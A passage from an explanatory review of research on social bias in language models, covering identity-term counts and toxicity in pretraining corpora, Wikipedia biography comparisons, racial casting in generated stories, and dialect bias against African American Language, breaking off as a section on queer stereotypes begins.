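A corpus can contain hardly any African American Language but plenty of text about Black people, because reporters, academics and hostile outsiders also write about them. Researchers estimate the amount of this text by counting the documents that contain an identity term, but its tone is much harder to measure.

### How to read Llama 2's counts

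*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) counts how often terms that describe people appear in Meta's pretraining corpus. The paper takes its terms from a list called HolisticBias and sorts them into five groups, including sexual orientation and religion. The count is a good worked example, although the model is long out of date.

They then gave two kinds of percentage. At least one sexual-orientation term appeared in 6.67% of all documents. "Gay" appeared in 14.8%, but that is a share of the 6.67%. To get its share of the whole corpus, the two have to be multiplied:

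P(gay) = P(any sexual-orientation term) × P(gay | any sexual-orientation term) = 0.0667 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0099

So about 1% of the documents contain "gay". Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, which introduces a corpus of company filings, ran a similar count on C4 for comparison. The same multiplication gives these shares for both corpora:

| Term | Llama 2's corpus | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 10.3% | 32.8% |
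| European | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Christian | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| African | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Asian | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| gay | 0.99% | 1.42% |
| indigenous | 0.72% | not among the top five |
| lesbian | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| transgender | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| queer | 0.23% | 0.32% |

Small percentages of a large corpus are still a lot of text. Of the 365 million documents in C4, roughly 5.2 million contain "gay" and 1.3 million contain "transgender".

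Terms for nationality, race and religion are about two and a half to three and a half times as common in C4 as in Meta's data, while the queer terms are less than one and a half times as common. It's hard to say why, partly because Meta didn't disclose its sources in any detail. Document length also affects the figures, since a word will appear in a larger share of documents if the text is kept as long articles than if it is cut into short pages. It is therefore safer to compare terms within one corpus than to compare one term across both.

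### Words with other meanings

The 6.67% figure for sexual orientation is higher than the 5.91% for gender and sex, but it probably overstates how prominent queer people are, because most of the documents it counts probably have nothing to do with them. The five terms that Touvron and colleagues list for sexual orientation are "gay", "lesbian", "LGBT", "LGBTQ" and "queer", and their shares add up to only 30.2%. Even with no overlap between the terms, at least 69.8% of the documents in the group must have been counted because of some other word.

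The word "straight" is the most likely reason for the high sexual orientation total. Touvron and colleagues left "straight", "white" and "black" off their published list because these words have so many other uses, but they seem to have kept them in the group totals. If so, a page about straight roads counts towards sexual orientation, and no more than about 2% of the corpus contains any of the five queer terms.

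Wang and Levy dropped the ambiguous words, including "bi", "pan", "ace" and "poly". They found sexual orientation terms in 2.6% of C4 documents, and more than half of those documents contain "gay". This figure is much closer to measuring what a reader would expect.

But dropping "Black", the usual word for Black people, means that neither study can report how often a corpus mentions them. "African" is a poor substitute because it also matches pages about African elephants, and an article about Black families in Detroit may never use it.

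Other terms in the table have similar problems. "Latin" is also a language, and "indigenous" can describe plants as well as people. Touvron and colleagues count "Indian" as a nationality, but it can also refer to Native Americans. "Masculine" and "feminine" are the most common gender terms in the company filings. Each appears in about two-thirds of the filings that mention gender, presumably because contracts often state that masculine words include the feminine. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) notes that leftover Spanish in the Pile may inflate the count of the pronoun "he", which is also a Spanish verb form.

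### Majorities that go unnamed

The top five sexual-orientation terms in Llama 2's corpus all refer to queer people. This fits writers' habit of leaving majority identities unnamed, which linguists call markedness. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Wikipedia's categories. Barack Obama's page was in "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's was in "Governors of Texas", which doesn't mention that he is white.

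In Llama 2's corpus, "he" and its forms appeared in 50.7% of the documents with gendered pronouns and "she" and its forms in 28.5%, yet "female" was more common than "male". Touvron and colleagues suggest markedness as the reason, meaning that writers mention men more often but are more likely to point out that someone is a woman.

Searches for identity terms miss some text about minorities because people tend to name a minority identity only when it is relevant. An article about marriage law may use the word "lesbian", but a lesbian blogger writing about her broken water heater has no reason to. Such searches therefore overstate the share of writing about queer people that is about their being queer. The missing text may matter less for training a model than for auditing its data, since a post that never uses the word "lesbian" would do little to make a model associate that word with water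 heaters.

### What sentiment scores measure

A simple way to study portrayal is to look at which words share a sentence with an identity term. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus of the same name, did this for male and female pronouns. "Military", "criminal" and "offensive" skewed strongly towards male pronouns, and "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" towards female ones. The average sentiment of the surrounding words did not differ significantly between the sexes, so text can describe two groups quite differently even when their average sentiment is the same.

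*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used software to rate the wording of sentences in several corpora from negative to positive. Its racial terms combined words such as "black" with "man", "woman" or "people", which avoids most of the confusion with literal colours. Sentences with the "black" terms were more negative than the rest in every corpus analysed. For most other groups, the average score was neutral or slightly positive.

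The Pile's own analysis found slightly negative scores for most terms. It scored only the words that most often appeared near each term, so whether a group scores as positive or negative seems to depend partly on the method. The gap between Black people and other groups is more convincing because it appeared under the same method in every corpus.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Sentiment software scores the tone of the words and can't reliably detect the writer's attitude toward the people mentioned. "Police beat a Black man at a peaceful march" would probably score as negative, though the writer may be sympathetic to him. "Our library was a happy, wholesome place before it stocked lesbian novels" could easily score as positive, even though it disparages those novels.

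Differences in topic alone could produce the gap. Suppose that sentences about racism or violence score −0.4 on average and all others score +0.1, whichever group they mention. If 30% of the sentences about Black people are about racism or violence, their average is

0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.05.

If the share for another group is 5%, its average is +0.075. In this invented example, no writer is more hostile to one group than to the other. A real gap of this kind could come from hostility, heavy coverage of injustice, or both.

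The software used to score sentiment may also be biased, and researchers who don't check for this can mistake its bias for bias in the corpus. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) describes a test that uses thousands of sentences built from templates such as "[person] feels [emotion]". Researchers change only the person's apparent race or gender, so any consistent change in the score must come from the software.

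Emotion counts are hard to interpret for much the same reason as sentiment scores. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) found that negative emotions appeared most often with terms for non-binary people, then with terms for women, while positive emotions appeared most often with terms for men. Anger near the word "non-binary" might be a stranger's anger at non-binary people or their own anger at being mistreated. One of the study's corpora contained no non-binary terms, so the study could not measure which emotions appeared with them in that corpus.

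### Toxicity around identity terms

Wang and Levy make a better-controlled comparison. They took sentences containing each identity term from C4 and from the company filings, then scored both sets from 0 to 1 with Perspective, the toxicity classifier that rates some harmless AAL as toxic.

| Term | Average toxicity in C4 | Average toxicity in company filings |
|---|---|---|
| heterosexual | 0.139 | 0.054 |
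| lesbian | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| gay | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| Christian | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| Mexican | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Asian | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| African | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| American | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| LGBTQ | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| European | 0.026 | 0.011 |

Sentences containing "lesbian" have an average Perspective score of 0.011 in the filings and 0.109 in C4. If the word alone produced the higher score, the filings would score high too. Most of the C4 average must therefore come from the rest of the sentence or from how the classifier scores the word in that context.

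The ranking doesn't seem to reflect which groups are attacked most. "Heterosexual" is at the top, and "Christian" is above every racial term in the table. "LGBTQ" scores slightly lower than "American", although it covers many of the same people as "gay" and "lesbian". A plausible explanation is that writers use "LGBTQ" in news and policy, and use "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual" more often when discussing sex. All the averages are low, partly because C4's blocklist had already removed the most explicit pages.

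Wang and Levy also read some of the sentences with the highest toxicity scores. Those from C4 tended to attack specific groups. Those from the filings included discussions of animal breeding, discussions of diseases that affect some populations more than others, and company ethics policies that gave examples of forbidden behaviour. An ethics policy that quotes a slur in order to ban it can score as toxic, much as a news report about racism scores as negative.

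### Hate speech in web crawls

Estimates of how much of the web is hateful differ widely. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three detectors on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late-2020 snapshot. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Touvron and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over a tenth of Llama 2's corpus.

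| Method | Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more terms from a hate-speech list (Luccioni and Viviano) | Common Crawl | 6.4% |
| DELIMIT, a classifier trained on social media (Luccioni and Viviano) | Common Crawl | 5.2% |
| HateSonar, an older classifier (Luccioni and Viviano) | Common Crawl | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 Omni, pages promoting hate or violence (Mendu and colleagues) | Common Crawl | 0.2% |
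| HateBERT, documents with an average score of at least 0.5 (Touvron and colleagues) | Llama 2's corpus | 0.2% |

The highest estimate is about thirty times the lowest, and much of the gap comes from differences in what each method counts. Llama 2's developers, who chose not to filter for toxicity, scored each line of a document and averaged the results. If a 20-line page has one vicious comment that scores 0.95 and nineteen harmless lines that score 0.02, its average is 0.07 and it counts as non-toxic. Word lists tend to overcount. When Luccioni and Viviano required only one match from their list, the share of pages flagged rose to 17.8%.

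Even the three detectors with similar totals flagged different kinds of content. On the pages that Luccioni and Viviano read, the word list mostly flagged racial slurs. HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. DELIMIT flagged many pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Mendu and colleagues tried to separate pages that promote something harmful ("toxic") from pages that discuss it ("topical"). An article on the history of American riots would be topical.

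| Corpus | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence | Toxic: sexual | Topical: sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In all three corpora, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote them, by about six to one in Common Crawl and nearly twelve to one in FineWeb. This supports the idea that negative sentiment around a group often comes from reporting on hate or violence. But these pages cover violence of every kind, so many may have nothing to do with race or sexuality.

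The labels are also unreliable for pages that promote hate or violence, where accuracy matters most. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists label 491 pages by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The model was wrong about 27% of the pages it flagged as hateful or violent, and it missed 39% of the real ones. The main difficulty was pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. Harmful pages also made up a much larger share of the test set than of the web, so a larger share of the flags would probably be false on ordinary pages.

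Filtering seems to remove pornography more effectively than hate. The share of toxic sexual content is far lower in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl, but the share of hate and violence is no lower. Luccioni and Viviano found a similar pattern when they ranked pages by perplexity, as some quality filters do. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 1.4% of the sample but only 0.4% of the best-scoring third. DELIMIT flagged 5.2% of the sample as hate speech, and 5.8% of the best-scoring third. Such a filter is likely to keep a hostile opinion piece written in fluent, formal English.

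### The link with pornography

These figures on hate and sexual content are not broken down by group, so the evidence connecting queer or racial terms with pornography is indirect. It is fairly strong for lesbians, since most of the "lesbian" documents sampled in the C4 audit were offensive or sexual. But that sample came only from pages the blocklist had deleted, so the share of all "lesbian" pages that are pornographic is unknown.

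On people of colour, Luccioni and Viviano report that DELIMIT flagged pornographic pages containing ethnic violence, but they do not count these pages. They also cite research on the prevalence of sexual violence against women of colour on adult websites.

Dating advertisements may add to the problem. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) looked for words unusually characteristic of text about each religion. "Singles" was strongly associated with "Jewish", "Buddhist", "Hindu", "Christian" and "Muslim", but hardly at all with "atheist". Dating sites also sort people by race and sexuality, so many mentions of "Asian" or "gay" could come from similar pages.

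*Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study that classified 155 million of a billion Common Crawl web addresses as "sensitive". The classifier followed the European Union's definition of sensitive personal data, which covers health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The figure is therefore not evidence of harm, since it would include pages such as one for a gay teenagers' support group.

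### Matched biographies on Wikipedia

Biographies allow a more careful comparison, because researchers can pair people who differ mainly in race, gender or sexuality. Field and colleagues began with 444,045 English Wikipedia pages about living people. They matched each person with someone whose page had similar categories, giving more weight to rare ones, so sharing "American short story writers" counted for more than sharing "Living people". They matched people in the racial groups with Americans whose pages had no racial label, about 90% of whom appeared to be white, and people in the gender groups with cisgender men.

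Pages about Asian Americans were longer on average than the comparison pages before matching, at 738 words against 711, but shorter afterwards. Pages about African Americans went from nearly 200 words longer than the comparison pages to about the same length. The unmatched averages had mostly reflected differences in occupation and similar characteristics.

| Group | Pairs | Words (group / match) | Language editions (group / match) |
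|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 8,404 | 943 / 959 | 6.2 / 6.8 |
| Asian American | 3,473 | 792 / 854 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 3,813 | 1,017 / 1,027 | 7.5 / 7.6 |
| Transgender women | 134 | 1,115 / 837 | 8.3 / 5.5 |
| Non-binary people | 127 | 1,087 / 915 | 7.8 / 5.9 |
| Transgender men | 53 | 653 / 871 | 3.9 / 5.8 |

Asian Americans had significantly shorter pages than comparable people, and both Asian Americans and African Americans had pages in significantly fewer languages. African American women had pages in about 1.3 fewer languages than comparable women without a racial label, but in slightly more than comparable men. This difference would not have been visible in a study of race alone or gender alone. Some gaps appeared in only one language. In Spanish, pages about African Americans averaged 660 words, compared with 824 for comparable people, while the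 English pages about the same people showed no significant difference.

Transgender women and non-binary people had pages in more languages than their matches, so their biographies aren't sparse by this measure. But the "Personal Life" section, which often dealt with gender identity, took up 7.3% of the page for transgender women and 8.5% for non-binary people, compared with 1.9% and 2.7% for their matches. Field and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of "othering", which treats a person as a departure from the norm. It may also reflect what newspapers had written about these people or what the people themselves chose to talk about, and there are too few pairs to tell which explanation is right.

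In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) paired 1,340 biographies of LGBT people with matched biographies. They trained a classifier to judge, from each verb and its context, how much power and agency a person seemed to have and how favourably the writer seemed to see them. They were looking for differences like those in Alan Turing's biography, where he "accepted" hormone injections in the English version, chose them in the Spanish version and preferred them in the Russian version.

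Overall, LGBT people scored higher than their matches on all three measures in English and lower on all three in Russian. They also scored lower in Spanish, but only the difference in agency was significant. The pages described the same people in each language, so the selection of people is unlikely to explain the contrast. This suggests that a model trained mainly on English may learn a more favorable portrayal of LGBT people than one trained on Russian, at least from encyclopedias, which are a tiny part of most corpora.

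The classifier wasn't very accurate. Its scores in English ranged from 42 to 50 out of 100, and the people who labelled its training data often disagreed. Park and colleagues recommend using it to find articles worth reading, not as the only basis for conclusions.

One of their examples also shows that a low score doesn't always mean a bad portrayal. The Russian page about Cleve Jones, an American gay activist, says that he received threats after announcing on television that he had HIV, and that two men tried to kill him. The classifier scored this sentence low on power and agency. The English page omitted the attack and focused on projects such as the AIDS Memorial Quilt. An editor could raise a page's score by deleting accounts of violence against gay people, but readers would then know less.

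### Scarce, attacked or narrowly described?

Millions of documents in C4 mention gay men and lesbians, so a shortage of mentions doesn't seem to be the main problem in English corpora. The evidence points more to a narrow range of topics, with too much of the text about sex, especially for lesbians. The corpora also contain hostile text, but nobody has measured how much of it is aimed at gay men and lesbians.

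Mentions of transgender people are about a quarter as common as mentions of "gay" in both corpora, and there is little evidence on their tone. The Wikipedia biographies again suggest a narrow focus, since they give extra space to gender identity even for people known for their work. But biographies of famous people are a poor guide to how the rest of the web writes about transgender people. Less familiar identities could be scarce, since no term for asexual or non-binary people reached the top five in either count.

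The most consistent finding about Black people is that negative sentiment surrounds them in every corpus. Hate speech must contribute, but Mendu and colleagues found that far more pages discuss hate and violence than promote them. If they are right, much of the negativity probably comes from coverage of racism, crime and violence. A developer can't fix that by deleting the negative pages, because a model would then learn less about racism. More writing about Black people in other settings would help, but the stereotyped advertisements and lyrics in the AAL that survives filtering are a poor source of it.

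Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans fall in between. "Asian" is fairly common in C4, and neither "Asian" nor "Mexican" scores especially high for toxicity. The shorter biographies of Asian Americans suggest that there is less text about individuals than the count of mentions implies. For Hispanic Americans, the matched biographies show no clear gap in length or number of languages.

Indigenous people are the group most likely to be scarce in training data. "Indigenous" appears in 0.72% of Llama 2's documents, some of which must be about plants or animals, and Field and colleagues did not study a Native American group. A search for "indigenous" also misses pages that use only the name of a particular people, such as Cherokee or Māori, as many writers do. Without a count of those names, the size of the shortfall is unknown.

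## How do models treat people of colour and their language?

How models treat people of colour depends a lot on what signals a person's race. When a story prompt leaves race open, models mostly write about White characters and give minority characters the weaker roles. They describe African Americans favourably when a prompt names the group, but rate people lower for writing in African American Language (AAL). Models available in early 2026 still showed this dialect bias. When rating job applicants by name, the same models slightly favour Black and Arab names, the opposite of the bias researchers have found among human employers.

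### Half a million short stories

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this kind, draws on 500,000 stories collected from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations at school, at work and in relationships. Each situation had a neutral prompt, such as one about "an American student who excels in science class", and a prompt with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexuality.

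The researchers compared the characters in the neutral stories with the US census:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

Researchers estimated each character's race from their first name, using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. For example, if 73% of people named Jamal are Black, each Jamal counts as 0.73 of a Black character.

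Suppose that 5% of Johns and 73% of Jamals are Black, and that a model writes nine stories about a John and one about a Jamal. The expected number of Black characters in the ten stories is 9 × 0.05 + 0.73 = 1.18, or 11.8%. Black people are about 13.5% of the US population, so the ratio is 11.8 / 13.5, or 0.87. A ratio of 1 would match the population.

White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and setting. Their median ratio was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in work stories. The medians for minority groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Almost no names pointed clearly to a Native American or Pacific Islander character. Hardly any had more than a 10% chance of belonging to a Native American person or a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander.

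Couples other than a man and a woman appeared in fewer than 3% of the romantic stories. Shieh and colleagues identified these couples from pronouns and words such as "husband". Couples of two women had a median ratio of 0.28, and couples of two non-binary people had a median ratio of 0.04. Openly gay or transgender characters mostly appeared in stories about people who had lost their homes after coming out.

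Minority characters became much more common when the prompt called for a weaker role. This table counts some of the most frequent names in the school stories, across all five models:

| Name | Most likely group | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White (74.9%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White (88.0%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Hispanic (72.3%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
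| Juan | Hispanic (86.9%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black (73.4%) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black (86.4%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | Asian (68.2%) | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71.2%) | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was about 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star, while Sarah was about half as likely to be the struggling student as the star. Amari and Priya were exceptions, but only PaLM 2 cast them as stars.

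Shieh and colleagues call this figure the subordination ratio. Some values are very large, such as 1,308.6 for Hispanic boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios that large depend on very few stories, since Juan was the star only 12 times and another 12 would have halved his ratio. The direction of the imbalance is more reliable than its size. Minority groups were more common in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with 1 of 30 for White characters.

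The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the paper's examples, "American" describes only the character with more power, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". This could lead a model to make the other student foreign. Many stories fit that explanation, with Maria newly arrived from Mexico and Ahmed from Cairo. Even so, the models tended to make the American White, which the prompts didn't specify.

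Indigenous characters were rare and appeared in a narrow range of stories. The word "Inuit" appeared 13 times, 12 of them in stories about a sick patient. Of the 19 stories in which a Native American character had the stronger role, 18 were about teaching an old-fashioned hobby such as making dreamcatchers.

Later evidence on stories is thinner, but it suggests that adding minority characters isn't enough to solve the problem. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found too many Asian and Pacific Islander characters in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories about personal care and service jobs. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than its texts about White Americans did.

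### What a first name can show

Shieh and colleagues' software found the names in the stories with about 98% precision, so most of the uncertainty comes from inferring race. Fractional counting is fairer than giving each name a single race, but it hides some omissions. In the example above, a model that wrote only about Johns would still have a ratio of 0.37 for Black characters. Fractional counting also explains how Pacific Islanders could have a ratio of 0.66 when almost no character had a recognisably Pacific Islander name. Readers would therefore probably notice characters from minority groups even less often than the ratios indicate.

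The voter records introduce an error in the other direction. White people were 63.9% of the voters but 59.3% of the census population, so even names drawn at random from the records would give White characters a ratio of 1.08. That could account for roughly a quarter of the measured excess of White characters.

Native Americans are especially hard to detect by first name, because many have names that are common in every group. Shieh and colleagues therefore also searched for the names of Native and Pacific Islander nations, and most never appeared. The omission seems real, though name counts can't measure its size.

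Researchers also disagree about which names signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared three published lists of Black and White names and found no name on all three. One list of Black men's names includes Jamarcus and Tyquan as well as Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa. Two studies of "Black names" could therefore test different things.

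A name can suggest religion, age or class as well as race. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of imaginary people. When prompts used names associated with White people, GPT-4o mini made 80% of the imaginary people Jewish. When the names were associated with Black people, it made 46% Muslim. Both figures differed significantly from the results for prompts that stated the person's race, so the model was probably responding to the particular names.

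### The same words in two dialects

Dialect can signal race without names. In a matched-guise experiment, linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for text, using 2,019 tweets in AAL and their standard English translations. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each variety, with similar results.

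They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", then measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. The score for an adjective is the average, over all pairs, of

log [ P(adjective | AAL text) / P(adjective | standard text) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAL version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the adjective with AAL.

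Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the three older models associated most strongly with AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The researchers compared the results with studies of American students' racial stereotypes dating back to 1933. The models' associations with AAL were more negative than the stereotypes in any of those studies.

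Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models linked AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and standard English speakers with jobs such as professor and economist. When the only evidence in a trial was one text by the defendant, the models convicted AAL speakers 68.7% of the time and standard English speakers 62.1% of the time. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAL speakers and 22.8% for standard English speakers. These figures show that dialect can affect a model's judgement, but not how much it would matter in a real case, where the court would have more evidence than a single text.

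Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and text containing random errors to test whether a general bias against informal writing could explain their findings. They concluded that neither a bias against all dialects nor a bias against all deviations from standard English was an adequate explanation.

The same models were much kinder when a prompt named African Americans. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated with the group by name were all positive, while those it associated with AAL were all negative. To see whether training on human feedback had caused this gap, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

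| Average rating of the associated adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between overt and covert associations grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points because the overt ones improved while the covert ones barely changed. This fits the idea that feedback training corrects what raters can easily recognise as racist. However, the comparison covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways. Larger models predicted AAL text better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice, so understanding a dialect better doesn't necessarily reduce prejudice against it.

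### Dialect bias in newer models

Newer models still rate AAL speakers lower. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in AAL and in standard English with the same content. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed for AAL:

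| Question | Average change for AAL, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The result for professional tone is the least surprising, since most employers expect standard English and the ratings could reflect that convention. The convention does not explain the lower ratings for intelligence. The differences may not be the same size in ordinary writing, because Törnberg built the AAL texts from a list of grammatical features and used only 15 introductions and 20 messages. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more AAL features drew stronger stereotypes, so texts dense with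 these features could exaggerate the effect.

The bias can also grow when a model rates both versions together, as it might when ranking applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated the versions separately, they rated the standard ones as more articulate, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the versions side by side, its effect sizes rose by about half on average. Other versions of Llama didn't show this increase consistently.

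Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling a model which dialect it was reading often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt prejudice is milder. But their label named the dialect of a tweet, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people. A model could have learned to describe a group favourably without learning to rate its dialect fairly, so both findings could be right.

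### Names on job applications

Törnberg also tested the effect of names by changing only the name in 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. For Arab names, the difference was 7.6 points. By contrast, American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants in a large field experiment cited in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026).

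Other stereotypes remained in the ratings of names. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points on average. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, but 17 also rated them as worse leaders. Most of these differences were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

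The hiring advantage for a Black name is about a tenth of the penalty for writing in AAL. Törnberg ran the two experiments separately, so they can't show what would happen to an applicant with a Black name whose cover letter contained AAL. If the effects add up, that applicant would be far worse off than a White applicant who wrote in standard English.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 ranked applicants for medical residencies. The model favoured Black and Hispanic candidates in several specialties when their résumés stated their race, but showed much less racial bias when only their surnames suggested it.

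Race may also matter less than age in these tests. Bone and colleagues had ten open models choose between pairs of applicants for 76 occupations, varying the race, gender and age that one résumé suggested. They concluded that age discrimination was the main source of inequality between groups, and that post-training made it worse.

Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for name-based hiring bias because it's well known and easy to test. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't compare models before and after post-training. Developers' own tests can miss other biases. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten safety audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published about their own models. Of the 23 bias tests in these audits, 17 assumed to some extent that the user was trying to provoke harmful output. None of the six kinds of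 test the paper describes compares dialects or checks who gets which role when a model is asked for an ordinary story.

### Answering people who write in AAL

A model can also serve AAL speakers badly by misunderstanding them. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas and others, 2023) used 346 AAL texts paired with standard English versions written by AAL speakers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), it found that models often distorted the sentiment of AAL texts and failed to give suitable responses. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig and others, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on informal messages from native speakers of ten varieties of English. Kondapally and colleagues report that the models responded worse to some varieties, partly because they understood them less well.

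Newer models still have trouble with sentiment. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six open models label tweets in AAL as positive, negative or neutral, then label standard English translations of the same tweets. To exclude bad translations, the researchers translated each one back into AAL and kept only the tweets whose label stayed the same. The models still labelled 13% to 48% of these tweets differently from their standard English translations. A company that used such a model to sort customer complaints could misread many written in AAL.

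The study also tested whether models continue a text in the dialect of its opening. On a test set of 2,000 tweets, the six models chose a standard English continuation 76% to 89% of the time after a standard English opening. The dialect of the opening did affect their choice, but after an AAL opening they still chose the AAL continuation only 30% to 44% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception in the study's main analysis, where it chose AAL 63% of the time after an AAL opening. On the test set it did so only 43% of the time, so the exception may not be reliable.

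This matters most when a model edits or completes someone's writing. If the blogger asked for help finishing a post, the model's suggestions could gradually replace her way of writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used African American Language.

Writing in AAL may get a user better service in at least one respect. Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the instructions were in AAL. Answers to AAL instructions were also slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia, but more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

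Haq and Saldías think that safety training reacts to explicit identity terms but misses dialect, though their design leaves other explanations open. The prompts that stated the user's race also gave a job, sales executive, and the AAL prompts didn't. A language model also helped write the AAL instruction, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the researchers didn't recruit native speakers to write it. The result may therefore reflect how models respond to an imitation of AAL more than the service its speakers receive.

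## How do models write about queer people and handle their pronouns?

Older language models often associate queer people with insults and hostile stereotypes. In newer models, the clearer problem is that a character the prompt makes queer tends to talk about being queer, whatever the occasion. Models from 2023 and earlier also got neopronouns such as "xe" wrong almost every time, partly because of how software splits rare words. Some models make nearly everyone queer when a prompt forces them to state a person's orientation.

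### Stereotypes from a community survey

Most bias tests use stereotypes supplied by researchers or paid crowdworkers. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They combined 182 phrases drawn from the answers with sentence templates, names, pronouns and nine identity terms, then paired each sentence with a version about straight or cisgender people, which gave 45,540 pairs. For example, "No one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity" is paired with the same sentence with "cisgender" in place of "transgender".

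The test compares how probable a model finds the words that the two sentences share. For models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, the score of a sentence S is

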